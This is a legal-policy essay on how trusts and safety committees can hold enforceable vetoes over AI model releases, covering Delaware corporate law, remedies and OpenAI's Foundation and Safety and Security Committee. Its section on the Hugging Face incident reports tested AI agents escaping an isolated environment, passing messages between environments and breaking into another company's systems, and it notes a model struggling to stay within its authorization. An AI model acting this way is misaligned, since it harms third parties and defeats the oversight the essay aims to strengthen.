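Engineers can link the tester's report to the deployment log with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. If the tester records the hash of the model it tested and the company logs the hash of the model it deployed, a judge can check whether the two models are the same. This would have been useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to METR in two versions. The hash does not cover the software around the model, such as the tools it can use, so the log has to record changes to that software separately.

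An officer's certificate makes one person responsible for the file. A chief executive who must certify that the file contains every safety result has a strong reason to ask the staff whether it does. If the executive knew the statement was false, the trustees may have a claim for fraud as well as breach of contract.

The right of inspection keeps the other records accurate, but a mission body should not assume that it already has this right. Delaware law lets stockholders inspect certain corporate records. Since a 2025 amendment, though, this right has mostly covered formal documents, such as minutes and material given to the board, rather than records like deployment logs.

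### An illustrative clause

The following clause is a made-up example. It assumes an imaginary test, scored from 0 to 100, of how well a model can break into computer systems.

> *Illustrative clause: consent to deploy a model*
>
> (1) The Company may not Deploy a model without the Trust's prior written consent, unless the Tester has certified within the past 60 days that the model's final version scores below 50 on the Test. "Deploy" means to let anyone, including the Company's own staff, use the model, except to test it on computers that are not connected to the internet or to the Company's other systems.
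>
> (2) Schedule A names an independent Tester and sets out the Test, including its tasks, software and scoring. Neither the Tester nor the Test may change without the Trust's written consent.
>
> (3) A request for consent must include the Tester's full report, all the Company's own safety results, the deployment plan, and the chief executive's signed certificate that the file is complete. The Trust has 14 days from receiving the complete file to decide. The Company may not Deploy the model during that time unless the Trust consents sooner.
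>
> (4) Consent requires the signatures of a majority of trustees in office. The trustees may refuse if they believe in good faith that Deployment would endanger the Company's mission. Failure to consent within the 14 days counts as refusal. The Company may ask again only with a changed model or new evidence. The Trust does not waive any right by staying silent after a breach.
>
> (5) The Company may fix a security flaw in a Deployed model without waiting, if the fix gives the model no new abilities. It must tell the Trust within 24 hours and have the Tester retest the model within 14 days.
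>
> (6) The Company must log every Deployment, keep the logs for five years, and let the Tester inspect them and the models at any time. In a dispute, the Company must prove that it complied.
>
> (7) If the Company breaches this clause, the Trust may ask the Court of Chancery to order the Company to withdraw the model until the Trust consents. The Company agrees that money would not be an adequate remedy.

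The certificate in paragraph 1 means the trustees don't have to vote on dozens of harmless releases. Investors would probably object most to the good-faith test in paragraph 4, but they might accept it in return for a longer list of exempt releases.

### Four disputes under the clause

Suppose the company releases a model to customers without sending notice. If the deployment log shows people using it and the company can produce neither a certificate nor a signed consent, a judge could settle the matter from documents, perhaps without a trial. Morris James' *Chancery Enforces Preferred Stock Consent Rights* describes a case in which the Court of Chancery did so on a similar question. A hedge fund held preferred stock in a company, with consent rights over matters such as changes to its business plan. The court found that the company had violated those rights and granted the fund partial summary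 judgment, which is a ruling on part of a case without a trial.

The company's most promising defense would be that the update only fixed a security flaw. The company would have to prove this, and the parties would probably need experts to say whether the update also gave the model new abilities. Because the company must tell the trust within 24 hours, it would be harder to invent this defense later.

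Under the clause, a judge can settle a dispute about a changed test mostly from documents. Suppose a model scores 53. The company persuades the tester that twelve tasks are faulty, the tester drops them, and the score falls to 49. The company then deploys the model without asking the trust. A judge can compare the tasks in Schedule A with those in the report and see that 49 is not a score on the agreed test. The company needed the trust's consent to change the test, even if the tasks were faulty.

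Without paragraph 2, experts would have to argue about whether the correction was justified and what the model should have scored. The trustees might also invoke a general rule of contract law, discussed in the Chancery ruling in *AB Stable VIII LLC v MAPS Hotels and Resorts One LLC*, that a party cannot rely on the failure of a condition if its own breach materially contributed to that failure. But they would first have to identify a duty that the company had breached, which is difficult if the tester changed the test in good faith. Even with paragraph 2, the parties would need experts if Schedule A left out something that affects the score, such as how long the model may spend on each task.

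Suppose the trust receives a complete file on 2 March and does not reply, and the company deploys the model on 17 March. The receipt and the absence of a signed consent are enough to show a breach. If the clause had treated silence as consent, the date of consent would depend on whether the file was complete. The trustees might say that the company had left out an important safety result, and a judge could need an expert to decide whether the missing document counted as one. Paragraph 4 avoids that argument because the company has no consent whether or not the file was complete.

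Deployment inside the company is the case most likely to need expert evidence. Suppose 300 of the company's engineers use a new model to write software, and no customer has access. If the clause covered only "release", the company would have a good argument that it needed no consent. Here the definition of "Deploy" includes use by staff, so the company would have to show that the engineers were only testing the model on isolated computers. If the logs show the model editing the company's main software, a judge can reject that defense without an expert. But if the company says the computers were isolated and the trustees say the model could have reached the internet through a badly configured connection, a network expert will have to examine them.

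Managers could reasonably object to covering internal use, because researchers may try several versions of a model in a week, and waiting for a certificate or a vote each time would slow their work badly. A compromise might exempt small groups of researchers as long as the model cannot change the company's main systems. The clause also does not cover training, even though a model that learns by carrying out tasks on real computers could cause damage before the company deploys it to anyone.

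## Where the veto is written and what a court can do

Drafters can attach a veto to a class of stock in the company's charter, write it into a contract between the company and the mission body, make it part of a board committee's mandate, or have the company promise it to a regulator. The choice affects who can remove the veto, who can sue over it, and whether an act that breaches it is still valid.

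Delaware judges distinguish void acts from voidable ones. A void act has no legal effect, and neither later approval nor the passage of time can make it valid. A voidable act takes effect, but a court can annul it if the right person objects in time. If the company has only broken a contract, the act itself is normally valid, and the court decides what the company must do or pay.

| Where the veto is | Who can change it | Who can sue | An act in breach is |
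|---|---|---|---|
| Charter right of a class of stock | The board and stockholders, usually with the consent of the class | The holder of the stock | Probably voidable, occasionally void |
| Contract with the company | The company and the mission body | The parties, and anyone else the contract allows to enforce it | A breach of contract |
| Board committee's mandate | The board, unless the charter fixes the mandate | Usually only stockholders, on the company's behalf | Voidable, but the board can approve it afterwards |
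| Undertaking to a regulator | The regulator and the company | The regulator | A breach of the undertaking |

A right attached to a class of stock is hard for anyone else to take away. Delaware law gives a class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would adversely change its special rights, even if the charter does not mention such a vote. The charter should still say explicitly that the class vote covers mergers, because judges read class voting rights narrowly.

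Other stockholders cannot vote away a veto written into a contract, and the contract still binds a new board, but trustees who are tired of a dispute can give up the veto in private. The contract should state who can enforce it in court.

A committee's mandate offers much less protection. The board creates the committee, chooses its members and can normally rewrite its mandate by majority vote. If managers release a model without the committee's approval, they exceed their authority, but the full board can approve the release afterwards. The committee's members may also be unable to sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on a company's behalf because he owned no stock. Founders can strengthen a committee by writing its powers into the charter, which the board cannot change alone.

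When a company makes a promise to a regulator, a public official with legal staff can enforce it, but the mission body then depends on that official's willingness to act. When the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016, it promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British workforce within five years. The Takeover Panel, Britain's takeover regulator, could enforce these promises in court, but under the Companies Act 2006 a breach would not have made any transaction void. OpenAI has made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Both are elected, so a successor may care less about those promises than the official who negotiated them.

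### The Moelis dispute over vetoes by contract

Founders and large investors in Delaware companies had long obtained vetoes by contract, often just before a stock market listing. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The section does not mention contracts, and in 2024 a judge had to decide whether a contract could take so much power from a board.

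Ken Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in 2014. He held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026), and an agreement also required the board to get his consent for 18 kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing a senior officer, adopting the annual budget and renaming the company. The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund, which had bought stock in November 2014, sued in March 2023.

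Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled for the fund in February 2024. He applied a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), which asks whether an agreement substantially limits directors' freedom to use their own judgment on management policy. He found that the 18 consent rights, taken together, let the directors manage the company only as far as Moelis allowed, and he held the rights void. He accepted that a charter could probably have contained much of the agreement.

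Laster objected only to some contracts that limit what a company may do. A bank, for example, can still forbid a borrower to take on more debt. In *Wagner v. BRP Group*, another 2024 Delaware ruling, he wrote that a veto over major transactions might be valid in a commercial agreement but not in one about how the company governs itself. A mission body's veto would almost certainly fall in the second group, because it exists to govern the company's decisions.

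### What the legislature changed

Delaware's legislature responded that summer by adding section 122(18) to the General Corporation Law. The new section, set out in the Delaware General Assembly's *DE SB313*, lets a company make governance contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). In such a contract, the company can agree not to do something, or to first obtain the consent of "one or more persons or bodies", according to the enacted text quoted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (2024).

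The section requires the contract to be with someone who owns stock or is about to, although the person who gives consent can be someone else. An outside ethics board like Axon's could not make such a contract itself if it owned no stock, but a foundation that owned stock could agree with the company that a release requires the ethics board's consent. The contract should then let the ethics board sue in its own name.

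The company must also receive something in return. Its board decides the minimum, which can be as little as the stockholder's promise to do or not do something.

Finally, a contract term is unenforceable against the company if it contradicts the charter, or if it would be unlawful in a charter. Suppose a contract requires the mission body's consent to every model release, and the stockholders then amend the charter to give the board sole authority over releases. The company could argue that the contract term contradicts the charter and no longer binds it. The body therefore also needs a veto over charter amendments, which is safest in the charter itself.

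Section 122(18) does not remove directors' fiduciary duties, which, according to the legislature's synopsis of the bill, still apply when directors decide whether to make, perform or break such a contract. Directors might therefore decide in good faith that the company is better off breaking the contract and paying for the breach. A version of the bill published by the law firm Morris Nichols subjected the company to ordinary contract remedies for such a breach, so the size and speed of those remedies matter.

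*The "Section 122 Revolution" and What to Do About It*, an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the change will frustrate the corporation's purpose of fostering long-term investment. That worry is reasonable for founders who want to keep control after selling most of their stock, but a mission body might use Section 122 to make managers take a longer view than their investors would like.

### What the Delaware Supreme Court decided

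The new section did not cover cases already in court, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had waited too long to sue, not because the court approved of the agreement. This defense, called laches, applies to voidable acts but not to void ones, so the justices first had to decide which kind the agreement was.

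The justices asked whether the fund had shown that "there are no lawful means" by which Moelis's company could have achieved the same arrangement, not whether the method it used was lawful. The company could have put all the disputed terms in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable, and the fund's delay defeated the claim. The justices stressed that "we are not assessing the enforceability of the challenged provisions". Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that they also avoided ruling on the substance of section 122(18).

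Laster examined the consequences in June 2026, when he approved a settlement over similar vetoes at an insurance company (Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*). On his reading, the Supreme Court removed several doubts lawyers had about how far a charter can go. He concluded that a charter can require a stockholder's consent before the board even considers a merger, that it can intrude on directors' core duties, and that it can contain a long list of vetoes if each one is acceptable on its own.

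This favors mission bodies, but a trial judge inferred it from a decision about delay. The Supreme Court was not considering a charter veto, and it could still find a limit on such vetoes when it does. A consent right over dangerous model releases would probably survive more easily than the Moelis list, because it leaves the board in charge of most of the business.

The decision also affects what happens when a company ignores a veto. In *STAAR Surgical v. Waggoner* (1991), a chief executive had guaranteed his company's debts in return for convertible preferred stock. The board had never formally adopted the documents that created the stock, so the Delaware Supreme Court held the stock void, however unfair that was to him. Laster thinks the same stock would now be only voidable, because the company could have issued it properly.

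Suppose an AI company issues new stock without the consent that its charter requires from the mission body. Under the older cases, the body could have argued that the stock was void and that its own delay in suing did not matter. Now the company can reply that the stock is only voidable, because it could have issued the same stock with consent. The Supreme Court still treats as void some acts that a charter specifically prohibits, so the body might win. But it would be unwise to rely on that, and a body that discovers a breach should sue within weeks.

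An investor's delay in suing can also help a mission body. Delaware judges usually treat three years as a guide to how long is too long, so an investor has limited time to challenge the validity of a contractual veto. But Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* connects this protection to full disclosure of the agreement when the company adopts it. Investors can hardly be faulted for failing to challenge a veto that nobody told them about, so a mission body has a practical reason to publish its contract.

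### Dividing the terms between charter and contract

A mission body that owns stock can now fairly safely put a consent right over listed actions, including model releases, in a contract, along with the procedure for using it. The contract is also the better place for tests, deadlines, document lists and inspection rights, because the parties will need to update them as models change. The rights that protect the arrangement itself belong in the charter, because the charter binds investors who never signed the contract. These rights are vetoes over changes to the mission, charter amendments, mergers and new classes of stock, and the power to appoint directors.

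Drafters can connect the charter to the contract because Delaware law lets a charter provision depend on outside facts, if the charter clearly explains how those facts affect the provision. A charter could require the mission body's consent to release any model that fails a test described in the contract. The veto would then be in the charter, but engineers and trustees could agree on a better test without a stockholder vote. The charter should still require the body's written consent to any change in the test.

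Investors may ask for a fiduciary out, an exception that lets the directors act without the veto holder's consent when their fiduciary duties require it. The Goosehead settlement added one to founders' vetoes over matters such as mergers, large stock issues and charter amendments. The board can now act without the founders' consent if it reasonably determines that its duties make this necessary. It must normally give the founders notice and a chance to speak at a board meeting first, and they can go to court over whether the determination was reasonable.

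An exception for directors' duties would turn a mission body's veto into something close to a consultation right with a chance to sue. Directors who want to release a model could conclude that waiting would damage the company so badly that their duties required the release. A body that has to accept such an exception should limit it to narrow emergencies and require the company to wait for a judge's ruling.

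Goosehead's founders keep their rights as long as they own at least 10% of the common stock, and they have kept them after selling so many shares that they no longer hold a majority of the votes. But a foundation that protects a company's mission could lose a veto with the same threshold without selling any shares, because its percentage falls whenever the company issues stock to new investors.

### Getting to court before the release

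A mission body will usually want an injunction, a court order to do or not do something. To get a preliminary injunction in Delaware, which lasts until the judge can hear the whole case, the body must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would prevent more harm than it causes. The Court of Chancery can hear an urgent application within days, but that helps only if the body learns of the release before it happens.

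*Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials* (2012) is an encouraging precedent. The two companies had exchanged confidential information while discussing a friendly merger. When the talks failed, Martin Marietta used that information in a hostile bid. The Court of Chancery found that this breached their confidentiality agreements and barred the bid for four months. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order, partly because the companies had agreed in writing that money would not be an adequate remedy.

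Delaware judges do not always treat such a statement as decisive, but a mission body should insist on one. It should also ask for a term that fixes the length of any delay, for example until fourteen days after the trustees receive a complete file. A judge who knows how long the company will have to wait can more easily weigh the harm from waiting against the danger of a release.

A court's options after a release depend on how the company released the model. If customers use it through the company's own servers, a judge can order the company to turn it off and fine it for contempt if it refuses. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, strangers may have thousands of copies. The judge can order the company to take down its own copy but has no realistic way to remove the others.

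A model may do lasting damage before the company turns it off. Someone with a week of access could find weaknesses in other people's software, and would still know about them after the model was withdrawn. Trustees who plan to seek an injunction therefore need to prepare before any dispute, with a lawyer ready to file and an expert who can explain the danger to a judge.

### What a broken consent right is worth

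If an injunction comes too late, the mission body can ask for damages, but *Fletcher International v. ION Geophysical* shows that damages can be disappointing. Fletcher, an investment fund, held preferred stock in ION, a maker of equipment for finding oil and gas. The stock gave Fletcher a veto over the issue of securities by ION's subsidiaries. In 2009, while arranging a joint venture with the Chinese company BGP, ION had a Luxembourg subsidiary issue a convertible note as part of a short-term loan, without asking for Fletcher's consent.

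The Court of Chancery ruled in May 2010 that ION had breached Fletcher's right, but the joint venture had already closed, so the parties had to put a price on the lost veto. In December 2013 Chancellor Leo Strine set that price by estimating what ION would have paid for Fletcher's consent if it had asked and the two had negotiated.

Fletcher claimed tens of millions of dollars, arguing that its veto could have held up financing that ION badly needed. Strine awarded $300,000 plus interest. ION would not have paid much for Fletcher's consent, because it could easily have avoided the veto by restructuring the loan so that the subsidiary issued no securities.

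This is the agenda-setter model applied by a court, with the company's next-best plan as the fallback outcome. Suppose an AI company would earn an extra $400 million by releasing a model now rather than in six months. If it had no alternative, a judge might assume the two sides would have split that gain equally, and award $200 million. If the company could have earned $390 million of the gain through a limited release that needed no consent, the consent was worth at most $10 million to it, and an equal split would produce an award of at most $5 million.

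A mission body faces a further difficulty because it should not be selling its consent at all. Its trustees would have to testify about the price at which they would have allowed a release they considered dangerous. If they say no price would have been enough, they help their case for an injunction but give the judge no basis for calculating damages. A trust with no financial stake may also be unable to show any loss of its own, since the people at risk are members of the public.

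The parties can agree on damages in advance, but Delaware courts will not enforce the amount if they consider it a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to measure. A consequence that needs no calculation may be better. For example, Spanish Broadcasting System's preferred stockholders were to gain two board seats if dividends stayed unpaid for long enough. An AI company's charter could give the mission body additional seats if the company releases a model without consent. Delaware has a fast court procedure for disputes about who is a director, so the body could enforce this within months. That would not undo the release, but managers who expected to lose control of the board would consider more carefully whether to release a model without consent.

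### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Someone other than the mission body might want to sue when an AI company neglects its public purpose. If the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty under section 367 of the Delaware Code.

Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023) requires the plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. In a company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would therefore need about $10 billion in stock before a listing but only $2 million after it. People often expect going public to weaken an AI company's mission, but it also makes it far easier for a small group of investors to sue in the mission's defense.

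They would still have to meet the other rules for suing on a company's behalf, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*. One rule generally requires them to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. The standard for judging the directors' decision is also lenient. Informed directors with no personal interest in the outcome satisfy the balancing duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. A judge could easily find that a release with some safety testing meets that standard.

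Under the statute, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so members of the public cannot sue. Lawmakers sensibly set this limit because nearly everyone has some interest in AI developing safely, and if everyone could sue, an AI company might have to defend every product decision in court. Someone harmed by a model may have an ordinary claim for damages, but that claim would concern the injury, not how the directors balanced their duties.

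A mission body might also fail to qualify. A foundation that owns a large part of the company would easily meet the threshold. But a trust whose few shares carry votes and no right to profits may own far less than 2% of the shares, and its shares may have no market value because nobody can trade them. The trust could still sue over its own veto, because section 367 applies only to the balancing duty.

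### Vetoes over bankruptcy

An AI company that runs out of money could file for bankruptcy and sell its models to whoever pays most. A mission body might want a veto over the filing to prevent this. But federal bankruptcy law does not let a company simply promise never to file, and courts disagree about when a veto amounts to such a promise.

Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, had defaulted on its debt to an investment fund managed by EIG. In 2015, in a deal to delay collection, EIG bought one ownership unit for $1, and the company changed its operating agreement to require every unit holder's approval for a bankruptcy filing. The company filed in 2016 without EIG's approval. Judge Kevin Carey, of the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware, refused to dismiss the case. He held that the veto was void as contrary to federal public policy, because EIG was essentially a creditor and owed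 no duty to anyone but itself when deciding whether to allow a filing.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a veto in *Franchise Services of North America* (2018). A subsidiary of the bank Macquarie had invested $15 million in a car rental company in return for preferred stock, and the charter required the subsidiary's consent to a bankruptcy filing. The company filed in 2017 without that consent, and the court upheld the dismissal of the case. Macquarie also claimed that the company owed it fees, but the court reasoned that a genuine stockholder does not lose its vote by also being a creditor. It expressly left open whether a veto would hold if a creditor had obtained it through a token share.

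The facts explain much, but not all, of the difference between these two decisions. In Pace Industries (2020), a second Delaware bankruptcy judge refused to enforce a veto held by a preferred stockholder with a real investment. A company's managers often have some choice about where to file for bankruptcy, and a Delaware corporation can file in Delaware.

A mission trust fits neither pattern well. Like EIG, it may hold stock with almost no financial value, but it is not a creditor trying to collect a debt. Its trustees owe duties to the trust's purpose, but not necessarily to the company. A judge could accept the veto as a legitimate part of the company's governance, or see it as one outsider's power to keep an insolvent company out of bankruptcy court. Independent directors appointed by the trust are a safer way to influence the decision, because they owe the company the usual duties. In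 *Lake Michigan Beach Pottawattamie Resort* (2016), an Illinois bankruptcy judge indicated that a director's power to block a filing could be valid if the director owed the company those duties.

If the company does file for bankruptcy, its other promises to the mission body become less secure. A bankrupt company can ask the court for permission to stop performing a contract. If the court agrees, the other party has a claim for damages, usually as an unsecured creditor, and after *Fletcher* a claim for a lost veto may not be worth much. A charter veto is also vulnerable, because section 303 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a company amend its charter to carry out a court-approved reorganization plan without any further vote by its directors or stockholders.

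## What OpenAI's foundation can block

The OpenAI Foundation relies on all four places where drafters can put a veto. OpenAI Group's charter gives rights to the Foundation's Class N stock, and the Foundation's board gives a mandate to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). A contract with OpenAI Group should give the SSC a veto over safety matters, and promises to two attorneys general support the other three. The fullest public list of these rights is the memorandum that the Foundation signed with the California Attorney General in October 2025. Delaware's Attorney General announced largely matching commitments the next day.

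| Power | Who holds it | Kind of right | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving six listed corporate acts | The Foundation | Veto | OpenAI Group may not act |
| Approving actions on safety and security | The SSC | Veto, by contract | OpenAI Group may not act, if the contract covers the action |
| Halting a release or requiring other safeguards | The SSC | Power to give orders | The release goes ahead |
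| Choosing and removing directors | The Foundation | Appointment right | The directors stay |
| Attending board meetings and seeing what the board sees | The SSC's chair | Information right | Nothing changes |
| 21 days' warning of certain changes | The attorneys general | Notice right | The Foundation may consent once the time has passed |

### The six corporate acts

As long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval in advance to:

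- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission
- agree to or complete a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue stock that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B stock
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the rights of the Class N holder

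A judge could easily apply most of this list. Filed documents show whether a company has amended its charter or issued a class of stock, and because these acts require the Foundation's prior written approval, its silence blocks them. The meaning of some terms would be open to dispute. "Deemed Liquidation Event" is a venture capital term for a merger or sale that entitles investors to payment as if the company had closed down. The memorandum leaves out the definition that would settle whether this includes a permanent license of OpenAI's models.

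The wording on mergers may leave a gap. The last item covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", the language Delaware judges look for, but it applies only if the change hurts the Class N holder disproportionately. The item that protects the mission mentions only amendments. OpenAI Group might therefore be able to weaken its mission through a merger, much as Juniper avoided Benchmark's veto, and argue that the change affected every stockholder alike. The "definitive documents" that the memorandum refers to for further detail may close the gap. OpenAI Group's directors would also have to approve the merger, and the Foundation can remove them.

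In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI Group had taken any of the six steps without approval, and reported that the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring. The vetoes would end if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, a decision for its board.

### What the safety veto covers

The SSC's approval right over actions relating to safety and security is far more relevant to a dangerous model, but its terms are much harder to check. OpenAI promised that the right would be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" (the 2025 restructuring). More broadly, the committee oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. A resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority.

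An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a particular action needs the committee's approval without seeing the contract, the 2024 resolution and some evidence of what the committee was approving before October 2025. As of September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the resolution, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not disclosed whether the contract was in force. The Attorney General should have a copy of the contract, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to send him one promptly.

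The reference to past practice could work as a legal test. In the hotel case, *AB Stable*, Delaware judges enforced a promise to keep running a business as before, but they had years of records to compare with. The SSC had existed for little more than a year when OpenAI made this promise. If it had always reviewed finished models and never the tests that engineers ran on unfinished ones, OpenAI Group could argue that its approval right didn't extend to tests. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, since "safety and security" could reasonably be read to include or exclude that too.

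The committee's power to order a halt is easier to enforce. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A judge would need to decide only whether the committee gave the order and whether OpenAI Group released the model anyway, not what "safety" means. But unlike an approval right, this power works only if the committee learns of the danger in time.

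The people who granted these powers can also change them. OpenAI must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority. When the contract is amended, OpenAI only has to send him the amendment promptly, which could be after it has taken effect.

### What the committee has done with its powers

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. Soon after the 2025 agreements, he told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, The Independent).

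Kolter was more forthcoming on 12 May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model, and that it had met no pushback.

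This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers send it. The mention of a final review suggests that models normally go to the committee before release, as they would under a consent right. The committee's questions also seem to work as a kind of standstill, since the review cannot finish until the company answers. If so, the committee can delay a launch by requesting data, which gives it more power than formal orders alone would.

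Kolter did not identify the models in his testimony, and it isn't public how long the delays lasted or what changed during them. Both formal requests could date from before the 2025 agreements. The word "requested" is also odd given the power to give orders, and it leaves open whether OpenAI Group thought it had to comply. The lack of pushback may mean that managers take the committee seriously, or that it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. The evidence of a working veto would be much stronger if managers had kept resisting a delay they plainly did not want and it had still gone ahead.

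### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI had missed or underestimated several warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents in separate environments were leaving each other messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later.

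The harm came from a test inside the company. If the SSC's veto applied only to releases, OpenAI would not have needed the committee's approval for the test. But the committee's mandate covers model development, so its approval right may have extended to decisions about how to run the test. This again depends on the unpublished contract. The committee might also have used its power to require safeguards. OpenAI could reply that, under the words "up to and including", halting a release is the most drastic step available, and that shutting down internal testing would go further.

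The committee may not have known enough to use either power. Kolter may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings, and the company must give him whatever it regularly gives its board, along with anything else on safety and security that it shares with the board. But if an engineer's warning never reaches the directors, the company doesn't have to pass it on to him either. A stronger clause would have required the company to report certain events, such as any escape from a test environment, directly to the committee.

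OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the SSC about the earlier warnings, or whether the committee had any part in the decisions to continue. It did say that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had also published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

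The incident shows that the SSC's existence was not enough to stop a series of bad decisions on safety and security, the subject on which the Foundation has its strongest rights. Either the committee's rights did not cover those decisions, the right information did not reach it, or it had the information and let the tests continue. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which, so it would be unfair to conclude that the committee ignored a danger. Each explanation would call for a different remedy.

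### Two safety decisions that OpenAI made itself

In September 2026, OpenAI made two costly decisions that a safety committee might have been expected to force. It paused training of its most advanced models, then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had trouble staying within its authorization. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the second decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Neither that report nor CBS News, which quoted the head of safety systems at length, mentioned OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

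The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI later cited the training pause as an example of a safety decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. This is evidence in the company's favor, because managers who cared only about sales would have had little reason to stop training, particularly if no one had ordered them to.

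The Foundation's role in the episode is less clear. Managers may have held the model back because they expected the SSC to refuse it. Or they may have decided without considering the committee, perhaps because of the public anger over Hugging Face or because they were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI could help settle this, without revealing technical secrets, by publishing when the committee received each model and what it decided.

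### Whether the Foundation is independent

Shortly before September 2026, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. On 9 September, the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board but not the Group's, so two of its eleven directors served only on the Foundation's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, a critical assessment of the company's first year under the agreements.

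The attorneys general had required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano joined about seven weeks before that deadline. The two offices worded the requirement differently. The Delaware Department of Justice wanted at least two directors who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board, including the SSC's chair, and Christiano clearly meets that test. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director" in addition to the chair, where NFP means the nonprofit. Christiano was not a director of the nonprofit when OpenAI signed the memorandum, so a strict reading would have required an existing director to leave OpenAI Group's board. "Current" more likely means current at the deadline, and OpenAI's critics accept that the appointment satisfied the memorandum.

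Critics don't accept that the result solved the problem. OpenAI Report Card describes it as the bare minimum and the timing as closer to a public relations move. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing a director of OpenAI Group takes six votes. Christiano and Kolter would need votes from at least four colleagues who sit on both boards, and who might be voting to remove themselves or people they work with every month. The nine people who sit on both boards would also largely control whether the Foundation sued OpenAI Group for breaking the SSC's contract, and they would be on both sides of the case.

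The SSC's membership also overlaps with OpenAI Group's board. When Kolter spoke to the Associated Press, every member of the four-person committee except him sat on that board. The memorandum requires only the chair to stay off the board and does not set a voting rule for the committee. Under majority voting, the other three members could have approved a release that Kolter opposed.

OpenAI's case for sharing directors between the two boards is stronger than its critics usually allow. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, so a director who sits on both boards has essentially the same duty in each role. Shared directors also know the company better than outsiders would. Conflicting duties are a more serious problem on matters that nobody has classed as safety, such as how hard to lobby against regulation.

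Even with a shared duty, directors can have other reasons to favor the company. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. Altman is the only director who is also an OpenAI manager, so the company can say it meets the requirement for a majority of independent directors. But OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a director's outside interests count against independence. These ties give directors a reason to stay on good terms with management, though they need not make directors careless, since an insecure model would badly hurt a bank.

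The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI Group. In the restructuring, it received 26% of the company's stock and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain warned that this rewards speed when the public might need caution, and could influence the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The money would go to charity, but holding back a profitable model would reduce what the Foundation can later give away.

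### Who does the checking

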